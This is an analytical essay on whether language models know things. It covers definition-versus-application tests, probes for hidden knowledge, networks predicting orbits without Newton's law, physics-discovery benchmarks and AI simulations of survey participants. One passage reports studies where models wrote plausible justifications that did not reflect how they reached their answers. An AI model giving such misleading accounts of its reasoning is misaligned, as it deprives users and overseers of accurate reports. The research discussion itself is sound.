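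"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, with a correct definition taken as the initial sign of understanding. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example. The error rate was 40% for producing examples and 40% for editing them. The models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

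The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human could combine these right and wrong answers, but they support this with examples of the models' mistakes and do not report giving the tasks to people. Some tasks were hard to judge. In psychology, the models had to say whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias, and experts supplied the correct labels. Many people who can define the sunk-cost fallacy might disagree with those experts.

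Some students can also state a definition, such as Hooke's law, without being able to apply it. To address this problem, Mancoridis and colleagues try larger keystones, made up of a definition and several correct classifications. Passing these made the models only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. However, ten correct answers is a demanding standard, because a model that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent will answer all ten correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

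In another test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was an example. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in about 32% of cases, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 got 39% of its own examples wrong in the main test, which shows that a model can be consistent and mistaken.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to models used in 2026. The idea of a keystone is still useful because it explains why a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person. If teachers trust definitions because they have found that people who can define a concept can usually apply it, a definition is to that extent a *symptom* of understanding, and the connection may fail in a new kind of system. Correct use is a *criterion* of understanding, as it was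 for Wittgenstein's pupil. We would not say that someone understood rhyme if they could define it perfectly but never recognise or produce a rhyme.

### Stated reasons

When a model explains its answer, the explanation may support the answer without having led to it. Suppose a juror has heard conclusive evidence that a man is guilty but convicts him only because she dislikes his face. She is right and could cite good reasons, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows he is guilty, since her belief is not based on those reasons. Fierro and colleagues' test for justified true belief would miss such a case because they checked whether the steps in Llama's explanation were correct, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer.

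Models have given explanations of this kind. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, which found that the structure of a prompt could lead a model to give wrong answers about facts it knew, and that the model could then write a plausible justification. A milder example is the model that added 36 and 59 by one method and then described the method taught in school, since its answer was right.

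Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested more directly what thinking contributes to a model's answers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash factual questions that need no reasoning, such as who wrote a certain book. In one version, they replaced the text the model had written before its answer with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. On one set of questions, the model's accuracy rose from 20.6% when it answered at once to 26.2% with this meaningless text. On another set, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Repeating the sentence helped more than including it once, so the researchers conclude that the model uses the extra text to do more computation.

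The model did better still with its own thinking, so what it wrote also mattered. The researchers extracted the facts it had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. But a model that has listed other clubs in Manchester may be more likely to produce the Boardwalk, just as a person might, even though the existence of those clubs is no evidence that Oasis played at the Boardwalk. The text can therefore help produce an answer without containing a reason for it. It can also do harm, since the model was more likely to give a false answer when its thinking contained false statements.

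For questions that do need reasoning, Millière and Buckner report evidence that the logical validity of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct. Some models did better after training on nonsensical steps. This evidence counts against treating the written steps as a record of how the model reached its answer, though they may still be one in some cases. Researchers can test a particular case by changing one of the steps and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

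A person can know something without being able to state the reasons behind the belief. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France have forgotten how they learnt it. If asked, they might mention an atlas they have never opened. We would still say that they knew the capital, but were wrong about how they knew it. A model that gives correct answers and made-up reasons could likewise have animal knowledge of the answers, though not reflective knowledge.

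### Attributing knowledge to others

Some tests measure how a model attributes knowledge and belief to other people. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues built KaBLE, a set of questions of this kind, and used it to show that models often failed to acknowledge a user's false belief. Its tasks, listed in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), include checking a plain statement, confirming what the user believes, and saying what someone called James or Mary believes. Others involve chains such as "James knows that Mary knows that the shop is open." This implies that the shop is open, since people can know only what is true. If James merely believes that Mary believes it, nothing follows about the shop.

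These tasks measure whether a model can use the words "know" and "believe" correctly, which is different from whether it knows things. A dog can know the way home without any idea of what knowledge is, and a philosopher who understands the word "know" very well may know little geography. A model may even fail because it knows the fact in question. For example, a model that knows where Koraku-en is may correct the woman who thinks it is in Tokyo instead of telling her what she believes.

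It may not be a mistake about belief either, because the model may have misinterpreted her question as one about the garden. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes a relevant experiment. KaBLE expresses beliefs with "believe", whereas the new study uses 18 different verbs. It also compares instructions that require, allow or forbid a model to check the fact. If a model fails under one instruction but succeeds under another, it can distinguish beliefs from facts, and the researchers have learnt when it does so.

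The paper also cites Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that attributing knowledge and attributing belief are separate capacities. If so, a model could be good at saying who knows where the keys are but bad at saying who wrongly believes they are in the drawer. This is a reason to be careful about combining all of KaBLE's tasks into a single verdict on whether models understand "know".

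Attribution does matter for reflective knowledge, because someone who realises that her own belief is reliable is attributing a reliable belief to herself. But KaBLE's questions about belief concern the user and characters such as James and Mary, so a model might answer them well and still be unable to identify which of its own answers are reliable.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The tests so far rely on what a model writes. Researchers can also examine the lists of numbers it produces internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a property from those numbers. To build one that identifies correct answers, researchers proceed roughly as follows.

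1. They collect questions with correct and incorrect answers, and run each question through the model together with one answer.
2. They record the model's internal activity at one layer as a list of numbers, *h*.
3. They look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *w* · *h* + *b* high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by its weight, adds up the results and the constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
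4. They test the probe on questions that it did not see during its training.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used such a probe to look for *hidden knowledge*, meaning facts that a model has encoded but does not express. They asked three small models from 2023 and 2024, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined the model's knowledge as the proportion of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. By this definition, the same model can have more or less knowledge depending on where the scores come from.

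One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives some of the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model generates it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
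| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probabilities in the third column rank the correct answer higher in three of them, so the model's knowledge by that measure is 3/8. The probe's scores rank it higher in all eight, which the researchers count as perfect knowledge. Yet the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

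The probe's scores showed on average 40% more knowledge than the best of the methods that used only the model's outputs, which included asking the model whether a proposed answer was true. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never given the correct answer.

This is good evidence that the models carry information they do not express. But the term "perfect knowledge" is misleading. In the Volvo example, the probe gave both correct answers a score below 0.5, so anyone using it to sort answers into correct and incorrect would have rejected all six. It scored "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group". A person who thought Volvo was the most likely of the six answers, but still probably wrong, would not know who made the bus.

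A simpler explanation of the example is also possible. The probe may have learnt to favour answers that contain a word from the question, as the correct ones do here, and it would then have ranked these six in much the same way. This can hardly explain the results for spouses and authors, whose names do not usually appear in the question. The researchers also trained the probe on other facts, mostly ones the model had got right, which makes it less likely that the probe learnt the answers itself instead of getting them from the model.

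Other probes for truth have done worse. Millière and Buckner describe experiments by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) with probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They may have learnt to recognise a feature that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing different answers to the same question, though they did not test negations.

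Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a model's internal state as something like a belief. The state must track the truth and be logically consistent, the same method must detect it across different subjects, and the model must use it to produce its answers. A probe that scores well on new questions supports the first condition but not the last, because a model may contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether its answer changes accordingly, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. Even this may be inconclusive, because, as *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out, an effect on the answer shows that the answer depends on the altered state, but not what role the information in that state plays.

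### Whether a probe's reading is a criterion

A high score from a probe is, at present, a symptom of knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues chose training questions that the model had answered correctly, assuming that it probably knew those facts. They then found a pattern of activity that accompanied correct answers. A high score is like the roar that someone outside a stadium has learnt usually means a goal. If the probe gave low scores to facts that a model stated, explained and used correctly, researchers would conclude that the probe was faulty.

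Symptoms sometimes become criteria, as the state of the brain did for death, so people might come to judge what a machine knows by its internal activity. Wittgenstein's remark about the alphabet does not rule this out, since engineers can inspect how a language model is built far more easily than teachers can inspect a child's brain. But nobody has yet found a state that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, and the last condition would tie any such state to what the model does.

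It is hard to decide whether a model knows a fact that a probe finds but the model never states. People also know things that they cannot express at the moment. When a name is on the tip of someone's tongue, we say that she knows it partly because she rejects wrong names and recognises the right one, or remembers it an hour later. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge in models may be similar, and that a model may state the fact once the prompt resembles the text it learnt from. That would give us an ordinary reason to say that the model had known the fact. But they tested different models from those in *Inside-Out*, so nobody can yet say how many of the facts found by the probe in that paper the models would state if prompted in this way.

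If no prompt brought out a fact, and the fact made no difference to anything the model wrote, there would be little reason to say that the model knew it. On Stalnaker's account, knowing something requires both having the information and being able to use it. Gekhman and colleagues used the hidden information by letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers that a model had given, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Stalnaker's account would then allow us to say that the model and the probe together know a few facts that the model alone does not.

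## Models tested on physical laws and on individual people

A student who knows Hooke's law can usually state it and apply it to new cases, whereas a sister may know how her brother takes criticism without having a rule to state. Researchers have tested AI systems on both kinds of knowledge, usually starting with prediction because it is easy to score. The experiments differ in what else they test.

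### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by his law of gravitation, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, this law also gives the force on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a neural network that has learned to predict orbits has also acquired Newton's law.

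Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a network to predict the next position in each sequence. The network had the same general design as a language model but was not trained on any text. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems that were not in its training data. The average squared error for the next step was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet would stay where it was.

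Vafa and colleagues tested for Newton's law as follows.

1. They gave the network a sample of true forces and trained it further to produce the force on a planet instead of its next position.
2. They collected its predictions for the remaining points, where it had not seen the force.
3. They used *symbolic regression*, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to express the predicted forces in terms of the two masses and the distance.
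4. They repeated the search on five different samples of solar systems.

A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to get the other forces right. Instead, the search found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. For comparison, a simple program used the true masses, positions and velocities to estimate each force from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from the program's estimates in all five samples.

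This comparison favours the simple program because the network could not have inferred a planet's mass from the positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two true forces from each test system in the training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search still found a wrong formula, in which the force is proportional to *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

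The network produces only numbers, and symbolic regression will find some formula for almost any numbers, so we should not read these formulas as laws that the network believes. But the results do show that no single law describes the network's answers to questions about force. Someone who could say where Mars will be next year but gave a different account of gravity for every group of planets would not know the law of gravitation. We might still say that the network knows how to predict orbits.

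Kepler would also have failed this test, although he knew laws of planetary motion. The experiment therefore counts against saying that the network knows *Newton's* law, but leaves open whether it learned some other regularity, such as that orbits are ellipses.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were initially no more similar than those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this, and a network can hardly represent a force that depends on distance if it cannot represent distance accurately.

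Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates directly and trained them on simpler orbits, with one planet and a star of fixed mass. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. When it could use a hundred, probes of its internal activity recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. The reverse was true when it could use only two.

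A little mechanics helps to explain the difference. Over a short interval Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

*x*(next) ≈ 2*x*(now) − *x*(previous) + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it. A network with only two positions has to supply *a* in some form. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

The network that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately, because predictions from a long record are less sensitive to noise. So in this experiment, choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the network that represented forces less accurately. This strongly supports Liu and colleagues' view that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for having a model of the world.

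Their result is weaker evidence that the other network knew Newton's law. Because the star's mass never changed, the network could have learned at most how force varies with distance. It could not state an equation. Liu and colleagues only speculate that a network of this kind would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

### Models that can state a law

A general language model can state Newton's law because it was trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of whether three such models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would also use the law. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the star at the origin, and the true force at ten of them. In the instructions, they called the forces "outcomes" and asked for the missing ones.

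A student who guessed that the outcomes were gravitational forces could solve this easily. In one example, the outcome at the position (−26.06, −7.01) was about 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the star is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728, so the outcome times the squared distance is about 0.0212. The masses do not change, so this product should be the same throughout the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212/657 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

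Most of the models' predictions were poor, but the test required them to notice that the law was relevant as well as to apply it. If a student got stuck, a teacher would say "These are forces" before concluding that the student did not know the law. The researchers gave the models no such hint. All three models also date from 2025.

Other researchers invent worlds with different laws to prevent models from reciting textbooks. One such test, NewtonBench, alters familiar laws in 12 areas of physics. It scores the form of the law that a model states separately from the accuracy of the predicted values, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). This is sensible because a wrong formula may fit the data closely, and a formula of the right form may predict badly if one constant is wrong.

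*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds, some with hidden particles or forces that change over time. A model places particles, observes their paths, then submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts new paths. It passes only if the program's squared error is below 10% of the variation in the paths and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model scores the explanation using a rubric written by people.

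Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt, and half of them at least once in five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt. Its typical error was only 0.2%, so most of its failures were presumably in the explanations. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it tended to settle on one kind of law early and then adjust the constants. They also stress that GPT-5.5 had the smallest errors but not the best explanations. The evidence that its explanations were worse is weak, because the two models' average explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, differed by less than the margin of error.

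*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found a similar gap using data from published science. Models struggled to propose laws that both fitted the data and made scientific sense.

A model can state a correct law without adequate evidence for it. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and did not tell them to look for anything. In most cases, the room had one altered physical law. To count as a discovery, a model's report had to state the law correctly and support every claim with experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other models never did.

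In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the other colour independently. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which would have turned blue if each ball flipped. They stayed red, so the model correctly concluded that colliding balls swap colours.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law as often as GPT-6 Astra made discoveries, but none of Claude Opus 5's reports passed the check on evidence. On the traditional analysis, its correct answers look like true beliefs without justification. But the check was strict, and one unsupported remark about something else could fail a report. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a clue and asked it to find a law, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, so some of its earlier failures came from not knowing what to investigate.

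The table shows what each experiment tested.

| Experiment | Predicting | Stating the law | Applying it to a new kind of question | Giving evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues, orbit network | Yes | No | Yes, forces instead of positions | No |
| Vafa and colleagues, language models | Yes, missing forces | No | Yes, without being told that the law was relevant | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No, though probes looked for force internally | No |
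| Wiemann and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only new paths in the same world | Not scored separately |
| Yang and colleagues | Not scored | Yes | No | Yes |

No experiment in the table tests all four, and none fully tests both of the middle two, which teachers normally expect of a student.

### Simulating a thousand people

The best-known attempt to predict individual people is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which the researchers have since revised using a newer model. They recruited 1,052 adults in the United States, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire, and played games for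 real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

For each participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, the survey answers or both, and told it to answer as that person would. They left out the survey answers to any questions they were about to ask. The table shows how often different methods gave the participant's own answer to 150 survey questions.

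| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because nobody can expect a simulation to match people's answers more closely than they match their own. Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this figure, a calculation that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that simulations based on the interviews were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. This is less impressive than it sounds because, in the revised figures, giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% by the same calculation (59.3/79.5).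 It is more informative to say that the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer's accuracy and people's own consistency.

The simulations did capture something about particular people. In a check on 200 participants, simulations given a participant's interview and survey answers agreed with that participant 73% of the time, and with a simulation that had no information about anyone 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographic details were closer to the uninformed simulation than to the participant. Five of the researchers founded or hold a stake in companies that develop such simulations. The researchers registered the main analyses in advance, but not the version that combines interviews and surveys.

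Later work gives reasons for caution. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores, and found that many stayed close to what is typical of the population. Such predictions can have a low average error because most people are fairly typical, but they are inaccurate for people who are unusual. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes another dataset for building digital twins, as simulations of individuals are commonly called. It contains 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, with 88 of the questions reserved for testing. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model given people's full survey histories predicted about 56–57% of the tested answers exactly, and a better summary of each history raised this to about 62–63%. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate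 Human Survey Findings?* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers can depend on the order and labelling of the options.

### Where prediction fails

Park and colleagues' simulations failed on the games. In one, a person decides how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulation that used both the survey and the two-hour life-story interview had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave 0.28, so the interview did not help the model predict how generous a person would be.

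This resembles the failure of the orbit network, since both models answered one kind of question accurately but not another. It is weaker evidence of ignorance, though. Anyone who knows Newton's law can calculate the force from the masses and the distance, whereas someone may know a friend's character well and have little idea what he would do in a game with a stranger. There is also no formula for his character that researchers could look for in the predictions.

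The simulations also made people too consistent. The correlation between attitudes and political ideology had an average strength of 0.26 among the participants and 0.38 in the simulations. Someone who knew a conservative colleague well would know which questions he and other conservatives disagree on.

The survey is also an odd test of whether someone knows a person. Many of the questions have little to do with character, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work, and a sister might be bad at predicting her brother's confidence in public institutions. The personality questionnaire is a better test, but it counts the person's own answer as correct. If the brother describes himself as relaxed about criticism, a simulation scores well by agreeing, even if his sister knows he isn't. Park and colleagues did not ask friends or relatives to predict the answers, so the study doesn't show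 whether the simulations did better or worse than people who know the participants.

The simulations also worked without the evidence that matters most to Wittgenstein's good judge of people. The model read a transcript, so it had no access to tone of voice or facial expression. When the researchers reduced the interviews to bullet points, which removed people's own way of talking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Survey answers probably do not test sensitivity to expression, so this result does little to show that knowing people requires less of it than Wittgenstein thought.

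### Whether prediction is enough for knowing a person

There is a good case that sufficiently accurate and varied predictions about someone would be enough for knowing their character. Wittgenstein expects people with better judgement to make better predictions. Having met the person isn't necessary either. A biographer who has spent years on Samuel Johnson's letters may know his character better than many people who dined with him. If a system correctly predicted how the brother would take bad news, a joke or a loan, including when he would surprise his friends, it would seem arbitrary to deny that it knew what he was like just because it had never met him.

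The case against starts with the colleague who keeps a record of the brother's sulks, and who can foresee them without understanding them. The sister also shows what she knows by how she responds to her brother. When their father mentions the business, she may change the subject before her brother is hurt. Because she has prevented what she would have predicted, a test that scores only predictions misses some of the best evidence that she knows him.

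Shared life is harder to defend as a requirement. People normally come to know someone's character through years together, but this does not make those years part of what knowing it means. People who have lost touch with someone do say "I don't really know him any more", but usually because he may have changed. If the sister met her brother after twenty years and found she could still read him perfectly, she would say she still knew what he was like, even if they were no longer close.

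Knowing a person, as opposed to knowing what he is like, does seem to require acquaintance. The biographer knows Johnson's character without knowing Johnson. Park and colleagues' participants talked to an AI interviewer, but a different model made the final predictions from the transcripts, so that model's position was closer to the biographer's. An earlier experiment, *Generative Agents* (2023), tested whether 25 simulated characters in a virtual town knew each other by asking them questions such as "Do you know of Maria Lopez?" This measures whether a character has information that someone exists, which a person can have about thousands of strangers.

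The most reasonable view is that a system could know someone's character if it predicted their behaviour in varied situations and took their character into account when responding to them. Park and colleagues' results provide some evidence of the first ability, limited mainly to what people say about themselves, but no evidence of the second.

### The same score from different systems

Park and colleagues also tried a specialised program that sorts people with a large set of simple yes-or-no decisions. They trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions, and it then predicted a new person's answers from demographic details and the rest of that person's survey. It got 72.6% right, almost exactly what Claude Opus 5.5 got with the interview and survey. Nobody would say that this program knows anyone's character, because it only produces answers, like the device in Mr Truetemp's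 head.

If both systems score the same, the score cannot be the reason it is plausible that one of them knows a person. The language model can do other things with the transcript. Someone could ask it how to break bad news to the participant, or why she distrusts banks, and then check the answers with her or her friends. Park and colleagues did not test this, but such questions are closer to the ones people ask to find out whether someone knows her.

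The same difference affects what we can conclude from the orbit experiment. The orbit network could only produce coordinates or, after more training, forces. Its failure does not show that a general language model lacks Newton's law, because a language model can state the law, explain it and use it when someone asks about gravity. In Vafa and colleagues' small test, the language model had trouble recognising that the law applied. A language model that states the law correctly may also predict orbits less accurately than the specialised network does. The network is a better candidate for know-how about orbits, and a language model is a better candidate for knowing the law if it states the law and applies it correctly to new cases.
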